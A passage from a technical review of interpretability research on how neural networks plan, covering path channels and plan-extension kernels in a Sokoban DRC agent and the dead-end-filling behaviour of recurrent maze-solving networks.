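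All of these edits made the agent play worse, which damaging the network could also do, so Bush and colleagues used 200 further levels to test whether an edit could improve its play. In these Cutoff levels, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. The agent normally pushes the near box straight onto its target, which blocks the corridor, and it fails every level. Bush and colleagues wrote an arrow on the corridor entrance to show the agent walking in. With this edit in layer 2, the agent solved many levels by first moving the box out of the way, although the edit contained nothing about the box. Writing the correct push onto the box did no better than random weights in layer 2 but worked well in layer 3. They suspect that the network detects conflicts between planned walks and planned pushes in layer 2 or just after it.

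Working with their own agent in 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that adding a fixed multiple of a probe's weights made it move at random. They used the smallest change that would push the probe's score above a chosen threshold $\alpha$. With $h$ the hidden state and $p$ the probe's weights, the edited state is

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p).$$

If the score is already high enough, the edit changes nothing. When two plans were equally good, such edits could lock the agent into either one. When the researchers forced a worse plan on the agent and then stopped editing, it usually produced a better plan and followed it. The network evidently keeps recomputing its plan from the board, so a single edit may not last.

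### One channel for each direction

A probe mixes all the channels of the hidden state, so it can't show which ones the network uses for its plan. Taufeeque and colleagues later examined each of the 96 channels and found that many can be read without a probe. In a box channel for "right", a high number on a square means that when a box is there, the agent will push it right. They found 20 channels for the paths of boxes, 10 for the path of the agent and 29 that combine directions, and called these 59 the path channels.

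Some path channels are short-term and predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead. Others are long-term and cover roughly 10 to 50 steps. The agent needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel for the later push is active well before the earlier push, but the short-term channel for the later push becomes active only after the earlier push has happened. Box Push Direction records only the next push from each square, so it would miss the later push and some of the information about order that the network stores.

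To check their labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's values from simple features of the board, such as where the boxes and empty targets are. The correlation was below 20% for every channel. When they added the agent's future moves, the correlation averaged 66.4% for the box channels and 50.8% for the agent channels. A network that only copied the board into its hidden state wouldn't produce this difference.

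In the ablations above, the agent failed far more levels when the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier moves than when they did this to the other channels. The agent therefore needs something stored in the path channels, but erasing any information it had to keep for several moves might have had the same effect. To show that the stored information is a plan, the researchers also had to change the channels and get the behaviour that the channels' labels predicted.

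They edited channels in 10,000 positions to make the agent play a different move of their choosing, and counted how often it did.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
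| Probe for agent moves | 20.7% |

The two highest-scoring groups contain no plan. Four "grid next-action" channels mark the next move on the agent's square, and four "pooled" channels copy it across the whole board for the output stage. They score so high because they are closest to the output. The experiment measures control over only the next move, which a channel can have without holding any information about the move after it. The box path channels have somewhat less control over the next move, but they also predict moves many steps ahead, which makes them a plan. Agent path channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the experiment included positions where it was.

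Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from these results that probes find a representation that predicts behaviour without causing it, because probes also weight channels that merely correlate with the plan. The figures for the agent's moves support this. For boxes, the channels beat the probe by less than four points and the error ranges overlap, so the conclusion is too strong. Bush and colleagues also steered their agent through entire levels with edits made using probe weights. A probe's weights can therefore have a causal effect even if they only roughly match the direction the network uses.

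Two other agents that Bush and colleagues trained show more clearly that the layer where a plan is easiest to read may not be the best place to edit it. One has nine layers and runs a single tick per move. Probes could read its box plans in layers 6 to 8, slightly better in layer 8 than in layer 6, but edits worked much better in layer 6. The other is a residual network with 24 blocks and no recurrence. Probes read its box plans best at around the tenth block, yet edits were very successful at the first, where the probes were less accurate. If the network has already used a plan by the time it reaches a later layer, editing the copy in that layer does nothing, even if the copy is easy to read.

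### Why these plans are easy to read

All these networks keep their hidden state in the shape of the board, so the researchers knew where to look for a fact about a given square, and they could use tiny probes and display the results as pictures. But in the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, many channels are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, and the researchers had to work out each shift before the pictures lined up.

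Bush and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes plans are local to squares and readable by a linear probe. For a network without a spatial layout, such as a fully connected one that controls a simulated robot, they would have to probe a whole layer at once. A larger probe can do more of the computation itself, so a good score would be weaker evidence about what the network computes. Their other experiments don't test this case. Their residual network also consists of convolutions and keeps one position per square, and their preliminary work uses a Pac-Man game that also takes place on a grid.

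A probe can only find a plan in the form that the researcher tests for. If probes fail to find one in a transformer, the network may have no plan, or it may spread the plan over many positions, encode it nonlinearly or represent it in terms that nobody has tested. Bush and colleagues failed to find a list of upcoming moves in their agent, and if they had tested nothing else, they might have wrongly concluded that it had no plan.

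### Habit or deliberation

The edits and ablations show that the network uses the information the probe reads, but not that the agent deliberated. Suppose an agent always draws a route from each box to the nearest target and then follows it. A probe could read its future moves from the hidden state, the arrows would form connected routes, and changing an arrow would redirect the agent. The hidden state would meet all three conditions for a partial plan even though the agent never compared two routes.

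Bush and colleagues also gave their network levels with boxes and targets but no agent on the board. Routes from boxes to targets still appeared in the hidden state, even though no moves were possible. This rules out the explanation that the network first chooses each move by some other means and the routes merely record what it will do. It doesn't rule out a habit of drawing routes, which would need only boxes and targets. In some of these levels the network later lost the route altogether, and the researchers have no explanation for that.

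The Cutoff levels come closer to deliberation, because changing the planned walk changed what the agent did with a box in its way, so one part of the plan constrains another. But a local rule could have the same effect, such as one that discourages pushing a box onto any square where a walk is marked.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined a plan as a sequence of actions that an agent intends to take, and a search algorithm as one that considers many plans, evaluates them by their predicted outcomes and picks the best. They reported that the probes gave conclusive evidence of a plan that causes the agent's actions but "very little evidence in favor of *search*". They found no values attached to competing plans and no sign of several plans present at once, although their later work on path channels did find two routes active at the same time. They thought the agent's behaviour suggested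 search, but they couldn't rule out heuristics that cover several moves.

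## How a Sokoban agent extends its plan tick by tick

The routes in a Sokoban agent's hidden state get longer over the first few moves of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues traced much of this growth to specific weights in one agent. Their results make it possible to follow a route square by square and ask what kind of rule adds each one.

### The DRC agent

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* whether an agent could learn to plan without a model of its environment or a built-in search procedure. They designed the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). An LSTM is a recurrent network with a memory and several gates, which are learned functions that control what enters and leaves the memory. A ConvLSTM keeps its memory in the shape of the board and computes its gates with convolutions.

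A DRC($D,N$) agent has $D$ ConvLSTM layers and runs all of them $N$ times before each move. Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed a DRC(3,3) agent with 32 channels per layer. Each layer has its own 3×3 kernels, or filters.

After a billion training steps, the DRC(3,3) agent that Guez and colleagues trained solved 99% of new Sokoban levels. A value iteration network, whose structure imitates the value iteration updates described earlier, solved only 56%. The two did about equally well at walking to a goal among obstacles on a 32×32 grid (99% and 97%). The value iteration network had about 63,000 weights against the DRC's two million, so size may explain part of the Sokoban gap. Still, we would expect this pattern if passing values between squares is enough for walking to a goal but not for moving four boxes that can block one another.

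At each tick, a layer receives three inputs: the encoded picture of the board $e$, the output $h_{\text{below}}$ of the layer below, and its own output $h_{\text{prev}}$ from the previous tick. The bottom layer has no layer below it, so it receives the top layer's output from the previous tick. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, each of the four gates $i$, $j$, $f$ and $o$ has the same form,

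$$g = \phi_g\big(W_g^{e} * e + W_g^{\text{below}} * h_{\text{below}} + W_g^{\text{prev}} * h_{\text{prev}} + b_g\big),$$

and the layer then updates its memory $c$ and its output $h$:

$$c = f \odot c_{\text{prev}} + i \odot j, \qquad h = o \odot \tanh(c).$$

$*$ is a convolution, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $\phi_g$ maps the result into a fixed range. Gate $i$ computes candidate content, and $j$ sets how much of it enters the memory. Gate $f$ sets how much old memory stays, and $o$ sets how much of the memory the layer passes on. In this network $i$ and $o$ range from −1 to 1, so they can also flip a sign. The path channels are channels of $h$.

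To find out which parts matter, the researchers replaced one part at a time with its average value at the first tick of every move. Performance fell by 2.7% for the forget gate $f$ and by 21% for the memory $c$. For $i$, $j$, $o$ or $h$, the agent solved no levels at all. They therefore simplify the layer to

$$h \approx o \odot \tanh(\mu + i \odot j),$$

where $\mu$ is a constant. In this form the plan passes from tick to tick mainly through $h_{\text{prev}}$ and the kernels that act on it. A loss of 21% is considerable, though, so the formula leaves out something that the agent uses on harder levels.

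### How a path starts, grows and stops

The encoder, which turns the picture into $e$, consists of two convolutions with no nonlinear step between them. The researchers could therefore combine its weights with those of a gate into a single 9×9 kernel that maps the picture directly to the gate. In the channels for box pushes, many of these kernels respond to boxes and targets. A kernel for "right" typically marks the first segments of a path: a few squares starting at the box and going right, and a few squares leading up to the target from the left.

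Plan-extension kernels then lengthen the segments. If a box channel marks "right" on a square, a box pushed that way lands one square to the right, where the next push must start. A linear kernel copies the mark to that next square, and a turn kernel adds weaker marks for "up" and "down" there. The reasoning also works backwards, because a box that leaves a square must have come from somewhere, so segments grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

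Let $R(x)$, $U(x)$ and $D(x)$ be the strengths of the marks for "right", "up" and "down" on square $x$, and let arrows denote neighbouring squares, so that $x_\leftarrow$ is the square to the left of $x$. An idealized rule for the mark "right" is

$$\Delta R(x) = \underbrace{a R(x_\leftarrow) + b\,[D(x_\uparrow) + U(x_\downarrow)]}_{\text{forwards from the box}} + \underbrace{a R(x_\rightarrow) + b\,[D(x_\rightarrow) + U(x_\rightarrow)]}_{\text{backwards from the target}} - s(x).$$

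The linear weight $a$ is larger than the turn weight $b$, so a path tends to turn only where it can't continue straight. The last term, $s(x)$, is a stopping signal from the encoder and from channels that record fixed features such as targets. It weakens the mark at walls, at targets and beside boxes.

In the small level below, drawn like the earlier mazes, the box starts at (2,2) and the player stands to its left. T is the target, and everything outside the diagram is wall. The symbols > and v mean "push right from here" and "push down from here". The diagram shows only the strongest marks.

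```
first marks     1 extension     2 extensions
# # # . . #     # # # . . #     # # # . v #
. > . . . #     . > > . v #     . > > > v #
# # # # v #     # # # # v #     # # # # v #
# # # # T #     # # # # T #     # # # # T #
```

The encoder marks "right" on the box's square and "down" on (3,5), where the last push must start. In the first extension, the forward linear kernel copies "right" to (2,3) and the backward linear kernel copies "down" to (2,5). In the second, the forward kernel copies "right" from (2,3) to (2,4), and a backward turn kernel adds to it there because a box at (2,5) could have come from the left. The five pushes now form an unbroken route. Stopping signals cancel any further extension, which would mark the target square and the square behind the box.

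The second extension also produced a wrong mark at (1,5). The backward kernel places "down" there because a box at (2,5) could have come from above. But no box can be pushed down from (1,5), since the player would have to stand inside the wall. This error is likely wherever a box turns, because the player needs a free square behind the box to push it in the new direction, and the backward kernel extends the plan into that square. A rule that uses information from only one square away can't avoid the error, so the network has to remove the mark some other way.

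The player also needs a route, so other kernels copy the box's path into the channels for the player's moves, shifted by one square because the player stands behind the box when pushing. For a downward push, the player's mark goes one square above the box's. The player's channels have their own extension kernels, which connect the player to the box. After each move, the encoder detects the new positions of the player and box and sends a signal of the opposite sign that erases the step just taken.

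The actual weights are less tidy than the formula. The clean patterns appear when the researchers average many kernels. Many individual kernels show the ideal pattern, but in most it is shifted by a square or has an extra square or two. Some channels also represent a planned push with a negative number instead of a positive one.

The same kernels run on every square, so they can start and extend a path for any box without extra weights. This fits an earlier result from Guez and colleagues, who trained a DRC(3,3) agent on levels with four boxes and found that its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

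### How fast a path can grow

Since each convolution moves a mark by at most one square, a path can grow by up to nine squares per move at each end. The network also broadcasts the average and maximum of every channel to the whole board. These summaries contain no positions, so the network can't use them to place the next mark on a path. When Guez and colleagues removed the broadcast, the agent learned more slowly at first but performed equally well in the end.

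Taufeeque and colleagues report that on a 20×20 level, paths reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and from the target "within the first four steps". If a step is a move, the network had run 36 convolutions by then, and the paths had grown at 19 to 28% of the maximum speed. But according to its caption, the picture they cite shows the first tick of the second move, which is the fourth tick overall. The network had run only 12 convolutions by that tick, so the paths would have grown at 58 to 83% of the maximum speed. The caption's timing fits better with their use of the picture as evidence of fast growth, but the text and the caption can't both be right.

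On either reading, the extension kernels did less than the count suggests, because the encoder's 9×9 view covers about four squares in each direction and can supply the first few marks without them. A path also advances only in layers that have a channel for its direction. The researchers think this is one reason why the network has 20 box channels, although four, one per direction, could record a route. If several layers have copies of a direction's channel, a path can advance one square in each of those layers during a single tick.

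### Boards larger than those in training

The agent trained on 10×10 boards with a border of walls. Its final stage is a fully connected network with a fixed number of inputs, so the agent can't run on larger boards. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this stage, which has about 800,000 weights, with a 135-weight probe that reads the next move from the top layer. The probe's predictions are only 77.9% accurate, but the convolutional layers and probe together solved levels with two to three times the area of the training boards, including one of 13×17 squares.

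The agent struggles with long routes. The researchers built zig-zag levels of increasing size, in which a box must travel back and forth through parallel alleys. The agent solved these levels up to 15×15 and failed on every larger one. It also solved a level with a misleading corridor at 20×20, but not at 30×30 or 40×40. The agent failed on larger levels because the marks in its path channels became fainter as the path grew, and in the 40×40 level the plan couldn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares.

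The network copies marks from square to square by multiplication, so they can weaken along the way, whereas plain flood fill keeps every mark at full strength. As an illustration, if each extension kept 85% of a mark's strength, less than 9% would be left after 15 squares. The loss hardly matters on training boards, where boxes and targets are never far apart and paths grow from both ends, so training put little pressure on the network to remove it.

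Taufeeque and colleagues then tried weight steering, changing chosen weights by hand in the trained network. They multiplied the kernels that feed $h_{\text{below}}$ and $h_{\text{prev}}$ into the memory by a constant. Their main text says that a factor of 1.4 stabilizes longer paths and gets the agent through a 40×40 level. The appendix, which describes the experiments in detail, gives 1.2. With a factor of 1.2, the agent solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and the misleading level up to 40×40. The appendix also shows a 40×40 level at a factor of 1.4, where the plan gets stuck in a loop and the activity on other squares changes erratically from move to move. The appendix's figure of 1.2 is therefore more reliable, and 1.4 appears to be a mistake in the main text, or at best a setting that works only on some levels.

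The illustrative numbers suggest why the useful range is so narrow. Multiplying 0.85 by 1.2 gives 1.02, which keeps a path at nearly constant strength. Multiplying it by 1.4 gives 1.19, so every mark, even a wrong one, grows until the gates reach their limits, after which a negative signal can hardly remove it. The steering experiment also supports the overall account of the kernels. If the crude 135-weight probe had caused the failures on large boards, strengthening the recurrent kernels wouldn't have fixed them. Scaling all the weights, or only those of the path channels, worked less well.

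### Other training runs and other designs

To check whether the mechanism was an accident of one network's training, the researchers examined four more DRC(3,3) agents that differed only in their random starting weights. They labelled channels automatically, by testing how well each one separated squares where a given move would happen from squares where it wouldn't. All four networks had short-term and long-term path channels, and linear extension kernels that worked in both directions. The method could label between 28 and 38 channels in each of the five networks, including the original. It is a rough method, with an F1 score of 73.7% for the box and player channels when checked against labels assigned by hand.

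This replication covers one network design on one game. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that transformers, residual networks or LSTMs without a spatial layout may learn something different, as may the same design on another game. They also left 21 of the 96 channels unlabelled. They don't explain why a trivial change, such as moving the player by one square or slightly altering an obstacle, sometimes makes the agent choose a different plan that is no closer to the best one.

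Bush and colleagues give limited evidence about other designs. Besides the nine-layer DRC(9,1) agent and the residual network described earlier, they probed a DRC(1,9), which has one layer and nine ticks. All three are deep enough to build a route step by step, but they get that depth in different ways.

| Agent | Convolutions in sequence per move | Carries its plan to the next move | Where probes read box plans well |
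|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 9 | Yes | All three layers |
| DRC(1,9) | 9 | Yes | Its only layer |
| DRC(9,1) | 9 | Yes | Layers 6 to 8 |
| Residual network | 48 | No | Best at about block 10 |

All three DRC agents can extend a plan by at most nine squares per move, but in the examples that Bush and colleagues show, DRC(9,1) needed more moves than the others to form a plan. This is probably because only a few of its layers hold a box plan. If a path can grow only in those layers, it advances by about three squares per move instead of nine. The other two agents run every layer that holds the plan several times before each move.

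More ticks don't make up for too few weights. After 100 million training steps, DRC(1,9), which runs one layer for nine ticks per move, solved 84.9% of new levels, while DRC(9,1), which runs nine layers for one tick, solved 94.2%. Guez and colleagues found a similar order with much longer training. DRC(9,1) learned slowly at first but ended level with DRC(3,3), and it did slightly better on harder levels (94% against 91.5%). DRC(1,9) did worse. An agent can therefore learn to build plans without extra ticks within a move if it has enough layers.

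The residual network must build its plan from scratch before every move. Each of its blocks contains two convolutions, so by the tenth block information could have travelled 20 squares, more than enough for an 8×8 playing area. Probes for the player's moves, unlike those for box pushes, kept improving until about block 16. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network works out the box routes first and then what they require of the player. This order matches the DRC, where box paths pass into player channels. In the four levels whose decoded plans they show, routes grew from boxes and from targets across the blocks, and the plan was correct by the tenth block in two.

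Plan growth across layers can therefore look much like growth across ticks. But the evidence for the residual network is weaker, because it comes from probes and edits rather than from the weights. Extension kernels like those in the DRC, or some other method of refinement, could be making the plan more accurate from block to block.

### Local rules and the two senses of search

This mechanism is search in the broad sense, because the network explores routes for boxes on boards it has never seen and stops extending them when they connect a box to a target.

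Taufeeque and colleagues emphasize that the kernels contain part of a transition model. The kernel for "right" shifts a mark to the right because a push moves the box that way, and stopping signals rule out pushes into walls. Notably, the agent learned this without being given a model. But containing part of a transition model doesn't distinguish search from propagation, since flood fill also encodes which squares can follow which by marking only free neighbours. The kernels' model is also incomplete. In its idealized form, the rule moves one box at a time and has no term for whether the player can get behind the box, which is why it overshoots corners.

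The extension kernels extend every mark on every pass, as flood fill does, so they don't select which path to work on next either. Unlike in flood fill, each mark specifies a push, so a route can be read off the board without a second operation. The marks also vary in strength, with a straight continuation getting a stronger mark than a turn. This is a preference between branches, which the narrow sense of search requires, but it is the same on every board and doesn't depend on where the branch leads.

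The marks also don't measure how good a route is. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because the shorter one connects first and then suppresses the other. Flood fill finds shortest routes for a similar reason. To test this in the agent, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The agent took the longer one, whose marks were stronger on arrival. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, the agent took the short one.

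The positive marks alone therefore produce a flood fill that records directions and favours straight lines. Search in the narrow sense also requires the agent to be able to give up a favoured branch and take another. This ability depends on negative signals, which the same kernels carry back along a blocked path.

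## What networks trained on mazes compute at each iteration

A maze has no boxes that can block one another, so a network can solve it completely by spreading marks from square to square. Some researchers built this spreading into their networks. Others trained a general recurrent network on pictures of mazes and then tried to find out what it does at each tick, which they call an iteration.

### Networks with propagation built in

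*Neural network design for J function approximation in dynamic programming* (1998) describes an attempt to train a network that takes in a map of a maze and returns a value for every free square. The paper predicts that a recurrent network will suit the task because value iteration repeats one rule that links neighbouring squares. It also notes that ordinary dynamic programming always solves a maze directly and with little computation.

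In 2016, Aviv Tamar and colleagues built the whole procedure into a design they called a value iteration network. One part of the network turns the picture into a reward map $R$. The next part keeps a value map $V$ and repeats two operations a fixed number of times:

$$Q_a = W_a^R * R + W_a^V * V, \qquad V = \max_a Q_a.$$

Here $a$ is an action, and $W_a^R$ and $W_a^V$ are small learned kernels. The network then chooses its move from the values $Q_a$ on the agent's square. Suppose the kernel for each action copies the value from the next square in that direction, and the reward map assigns −1 to each free square and a very large negative reward to each wall. The loop then carries out the value iteration described earlier. This works even if the maze contains cycles, because the maximum keeps the better value wherever two corridors meet.

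Training still has to find the kernels, but the designers built in the maximum operation and the repetition. Values that spread through such a network are therefore weak evidence of what a network would learn without that help.

### Training a network to continue from any point

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) built only the repetition into their network. It encodes the maze image with one convolution, runs the same block of four convolutions repeatedly, and ends with three convolutions that classify each pixel as on or off the route. They trained it with 20 iterations on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 pixels, walls included, and tested it on mazes of 13×13 pixels. It solved about half of the larger mazes, and more than 70% with five extra iterations at test time.

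They also applied the output stage after every iteration. In their example from a network trained with six iterations, two routes lead away from the start at iteration 4. One then fades, and at iteration 7 the output matches the correct route. A planner that tried two routes and dropped one could produce this sequence, but so could a network that marks everything reachable and then erases whatever is not on the correct route.

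These networks often lost a correct answer when they ran for too long. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, made two changes to prevent this. The first, which they call recall, feeds the original picture back into the network at every iteration, so that the network can't lose track of the maze. The second changes the training. For each batch of mazes, the procedure picks a random number $n$ from 0 to 29 and runs the network for $n$ iterations without learning from them. It then runs $k$ more, where $k$ is random but $n+k$ is at most 30, and scores the answer. It also scores a separate, full run of 30 iterations, and combines the two:

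$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{30} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{n+k}.$$

Gradients from the second term pass only through the last $k$ iterations, which start from the unfinished state produced by the first $n$. The network has no information about which iteration it is on, so a rule that works only at iteration 5 doesn't help. Training therefore favours a single rule that improves any partial answer and leaves a usable answer whenever the run stops.

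For mazes, Bansal and colleagues found that $\alpha = 0.01$ worked best, which kept 99% of the weight on the full run and only lightly encouraged early answers. Even at this weight, the new term raised the share of 59×59 mazes that networks with recall solved from 83% to 97%. Networks without recall failed on mazes of that size. The best networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201×201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel.

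Bansal and colleagues then let a network solve a 13×13 maze for 50 iterations and replaced its whole hidden state with zeros. The network solved the maze again. When they replaced the state with one from a different maze, the network gradually returned to the solution of the maze in the picture. When they moved the exit two steps closer to the start, the network corrected its route within a few iterations. Each iteration must therefore check the state against the picture instead of carrying out the next step of a fixed sequence.

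### Filling in dead ends

The outputs of a network of this design, trained on 9×9 mazes and run for 40 iterations on a 33×33 maze, suggest a simple rule. Positive marks appear at the start and the exit, and negative marks at dead ends. Both kinds spread along the corridors. At a junction, they stop until marks have filled all but one of the corridors that meet there. The junction then turns positive if any of the filled corridors is positive, and negative otherwise, and the marks continue into the last corridor. In the end, only the route is still positive.

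This is a form of dead-end filling, the method of walling up blind corridors described earlier. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* describes its simplest form, in which each step discards every cell with only one neighbour left, except the start and the exit. In the maze below, S is the start and E is the exit. The numbers on the right show the step at which the rule discards each cell, and o marks the cells it keeps.

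```
maze                 step at which a cell goes
S . . . . . .        S o o o o o o
# # . # # # .        # # 8 # # # o
. . . . . # .        5 6 7 4 3 # o
. # # # . # .        4 # # # 2 # o
. . . # . # E        3 2 1 # 1 # E
```

The two dead ends in the bottom row are removed first. The shorter branch is gone after step 4, but the cell where the two branches meet, in the third row and third column, still has two neighbours, so it is not removed until step 7, when the longer branch is gone too. Step 8 removes the last cell below the top corridor. The number of steps depends on the deepest blind branch. Flood fill from the start would take 10 steps to reach the exit, the length of the route.

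The rule works when the maze has no loops. The remaining cells always form a tree, and a tree whose only tips are the start and the exit is a single path, so the rule can't stop while a side branch is left. It also never removes a cell on the route, because each of those cells lies between two others on the route and none can be the first to lose one of those neighbours.

The rule also keeps every cell on a loop, because each has at least two neighbours on the loop. If we open the wall in the bottom row, fourth column, the two dead-end branches join into a ring. Every cell except the start and exit then has at least two neighbours, so the rule discards nothing and returns all 24 free cells, even though the only path to the exit is still the same 11 cells. If we instead open the wall in the second row, fifth column, there are two paths from the top corridor's third cell to its fifth, one of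 two steps and one of six, and the rule keeps both.

Dead-end filling is propagation, so it never prioritises one corridor over another. Someone watching only the output would still see corridors appear as candidates and then vanish. The fading route in the example from Schwarzschild and colleagues could be a branch that the network never prioritised and had not yet ruled out.

Under the plain rule, a network never restores a discarded cell, so if it started from another maze's hidden state, it would keep the errors this caused. The networks of Bansal and colleagues did recover from this, so their rule must also be able to restore cells, perhaps through the positive marks that spread from the start and exit.

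All of this comes from looking at pictures of the output, and the 33×33 case covers only a single maze. *NeuralSolver* (2024) gives a similar interpretation of its own network, which has a different recurrent design. On a 61×61 maze, the hidden state settled first at the dead ends and last near the player. Seeing similar behavior in two designs makes the interpretation more plausible, but someone expecting dead-end filling may easily see it in any picture where the dead-end corridors darken first.

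### Mazes unlike those in training

Knutson and colleagues tested whether DT-Net, a network from Bansal and colleagues, solves mazes by dead-end filling. They ran that algorithm on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, and its output matched DT-Net's on 98.8% of them. Agreement on loop-free mazes proves little, because every correct solver gives the same answer there. The mazes with loops matter more, because DT-Net failed on them as dead-end filling does, by leaving the loops in its answer. Running DT-Net for more than 30 iterations didn't change those answers. These results are much better evidence than the pictures, but they cover only the final outputs, and a network could reach the same result in a different order.

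A second network, PI-Net, had the same number of weights but a different kind of training. It is an implicit network, whose answer comes from a hidden state $u_\star$ that another iteration would leave unchanged:

$$u_\star = T(u_\star, d),$$

where $T$ is the repeated block and $d$ the picture of the maze. Its answers on looped mazes resembled those of dead-end filling, but with pieces missing, so exact agreement was low.

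In every training maze, the start was also a dead end, with a single open neighbour. Knutson and colleagues removed this restriction and kept everything else the same. Dead-end filling would have solved all of the new mazes, but on 9×9 mazes DT-Net's accuracy fell from 100% to 72% and PI-Net's from 100% to 94%. Accuracy fell further when the start had more open neighbours, and extra iterations didn't help.

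A likely reason is that in training the one cell next to the start was always on the route. A network could learn to mark that cell without checking anything else, and this shortcut marks wrong cells when two or three are next to the start. Many of the mistakes were in the start cell or right beside it. But other failures left out large parts of the route, and the researchers found no pattern that covered all the failures.

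Increasing only the size of the mazes caused much less trouble. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99×99, 100 at each size, as long as the start was a dead end and there were no loops. Testing only on larger mazes would have suggested that the network had learned to solve mazes in general. On the training mazes, finding a shortest route and removing the dead ends give the same solution, and the network learned something close to removing the dead ends. The researchers suggest that this is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a system pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

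They also tried to fix this by training new networks on mazes with loops. Opening 1% of the walls in the training mazes raised overall accuracy sharply, especially for the DT-Net design. But as they added more loops, the networks got worse at mazes larger than those in training, and their answers no longer matched any algorithm the researchers could identify. An implicit network that they trained themselves did return a single valid route through some looped mazes, which dead-end filling can't do. In one maze its route had length 11 when the shortest had length 8, and they couldn't say how the network arrived at it.

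Teaching the steps directly doesn't seem to help either. In *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn't Help*, recurrent convolutional networks trained to imitate classical search strategies step by step learned to do so, but they generalized worse than networks trained only on the final answer, and their performance collapsed on mazes with a different layout of passages.

*MazeNet* (2024) applied the design and training of Bansal and colleagues to the harder task of connecting several points in a maze with the shortest possible network of paths. Its training mazes had walls removed at random, so they contained loops. In its pictures, faint paths grow out from the points rather than from dead ends, and they strengthen and become stable once they connect. The same design thus appears to learn different kinds of spreading from different mazes, although the evidence for MazeNet is again visual.

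The hidden state also keeps changing after the answer has settled. Bansal and colleagues had concluded from the shrinking changes between iterations that their networks converge to a fixed state. Knutson and colleagues ran DT-Net for 3,400 iterations and analysed the last 400. The state ended up alternating between two points in 79 of 100 mazes of size 9×9, and in 88 to 100 of every 100 at sizes from 19×19 to 59×59. The answers were still correct, so the output stage must map both states to the same route. A large change in the hidden state between iterations is therefore not evidence that the network has revised its route.

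### When training produces a spreading label

The maze solvers used small convolutions and ran for dozens of iterations. A study of a simpler task suggests that both features influenced what they learned. *Towards a More General Understanding of the Algorithmic Utility of Recurrent Connections* (Larsen and Druckmann, 2021) trained networks to label every "on" pixel connected to the edge of a black-and-white image through other "on" pixels. Spreading a label inwards from the edge, as in flood fill, solves this task exactly.

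They first showed by hand that a recurrent network with one unit per pixel can do this. Let $I_i$ be +1 if pixel $i$ is on and −1 if it is off, and let $x_i$ be near +1 if the pixel carries the label and near −1 if it doesn't. At each step,

$$x_i^{(t)} = \tanh\Big(\beta\Big[\,w\sum_{j \in N(i)} x_j^{(t-1)} + \alpha I_i + b\,\Big]\Big),$$

where $N(i)$ contains the four neighbours and $\beta$ is large, so that only the sign of the bracket matters. Take $w=1$, $\alpha=4$ and $b=-1$. An "on" pixel with one labelled neighbour gets $1-3+4-1=1$ and takes the label. With no labelled neighbour it gets $-4+4-1=-1$ and doesn't. An "off" pixel gets $4-4-1=-1$ even if all four neighbours have the label. Three numbers are enough for the whole interior of the image, and pixels at the border need slightly different ones.

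Larsen and Druckmann then trained several kinds of network, 50 of each from different random starting weights, and kept the best. Ordinary networks, with separate weights for each layer, never found the exact solution, even when every layer received the image and the network could have represented that solution. The best of them mislabelled 2.1% of the connected pixels and 4.6% of the "on" pixels that weren't connected. Using the same weights in every layer made the results worse, with errors of 17% to 25% on the unconnected pixels. A trained network performed as well as the hand-built one only when it used the same weights in every layer, connected each unit only to its four neighbours or to a 5×5 patch, and ran for 25 to 30 steps.

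With 10 or 15 steps, the same local networks learned a different solution. A label that moves one pixel per step can't reach the end of a long path in that time, so an approximate guess does better. Even a plain two-layer network had an error of 3.5%, compared with 13.1% for two steps of spreading. The local networks switched from one kind of solution to the other at about 20 steps.

The researchers inferred the switch from the kinds of errors the networks made and did not examine the learned weights, so they showed that the networks behave like label spreading, not that they carry it out. The result still makes the maze findings less surprising, because the recurrent maze solvers have local kernels, use the same weights at every iteration and were trained with 30 iterations, which are the conditions under which label spreading emerged here. A network whose parts can exchange information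 over any distance has less need to learn label spreading.

### Routes that don't spread

Two networks that read the picture through attention seem to find routes in another way.

Luke Darlow and colleagues introduced the Continuous Thought Machine in 2025. It is a recurrent network that attends to some parts of the picture more than others at each tick and outputs the route as a list of moves. They report that in a maze the attention moves along the route over successive ticks. This looks much more like tracing a single path than like flood fill. But attention weights show where the network reads from, not what it has already computed. If the network's image encoder has already stored distances, as flood fill does, the attention may only be tracing the route from them. Attention that entered a dead end, came back and took the other branch would be more informative than attention that follows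 the correct route.

Medeiros (2026), in *TACIT*, trained a transformer with about 20 million weights on a million loop-free mazes to turn a picture of a maze into the same picture with the route in red. The network changes the picture over several passes, as a time $t$ runs from 0 for the unsolved maze to 1 for the solved one. Medeiros divided the route in each of 20 test mazes into a beginning, a middle and an end, and recorded when the red pixels of each part appeared. In all 20, the three parts appeared at the same step. No red pixels were detected up to $t=0.68$. The network had 24.8% of the route at $t=0.70$ and 99.6% at $t=0.72$. Medeiros compares this to a flash of insight and concludes that the network perceives the solution as a whole and doesn't construct it in sequence.

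The training method offers a more ordinary explanation. It blends the two pictures in a straight line,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

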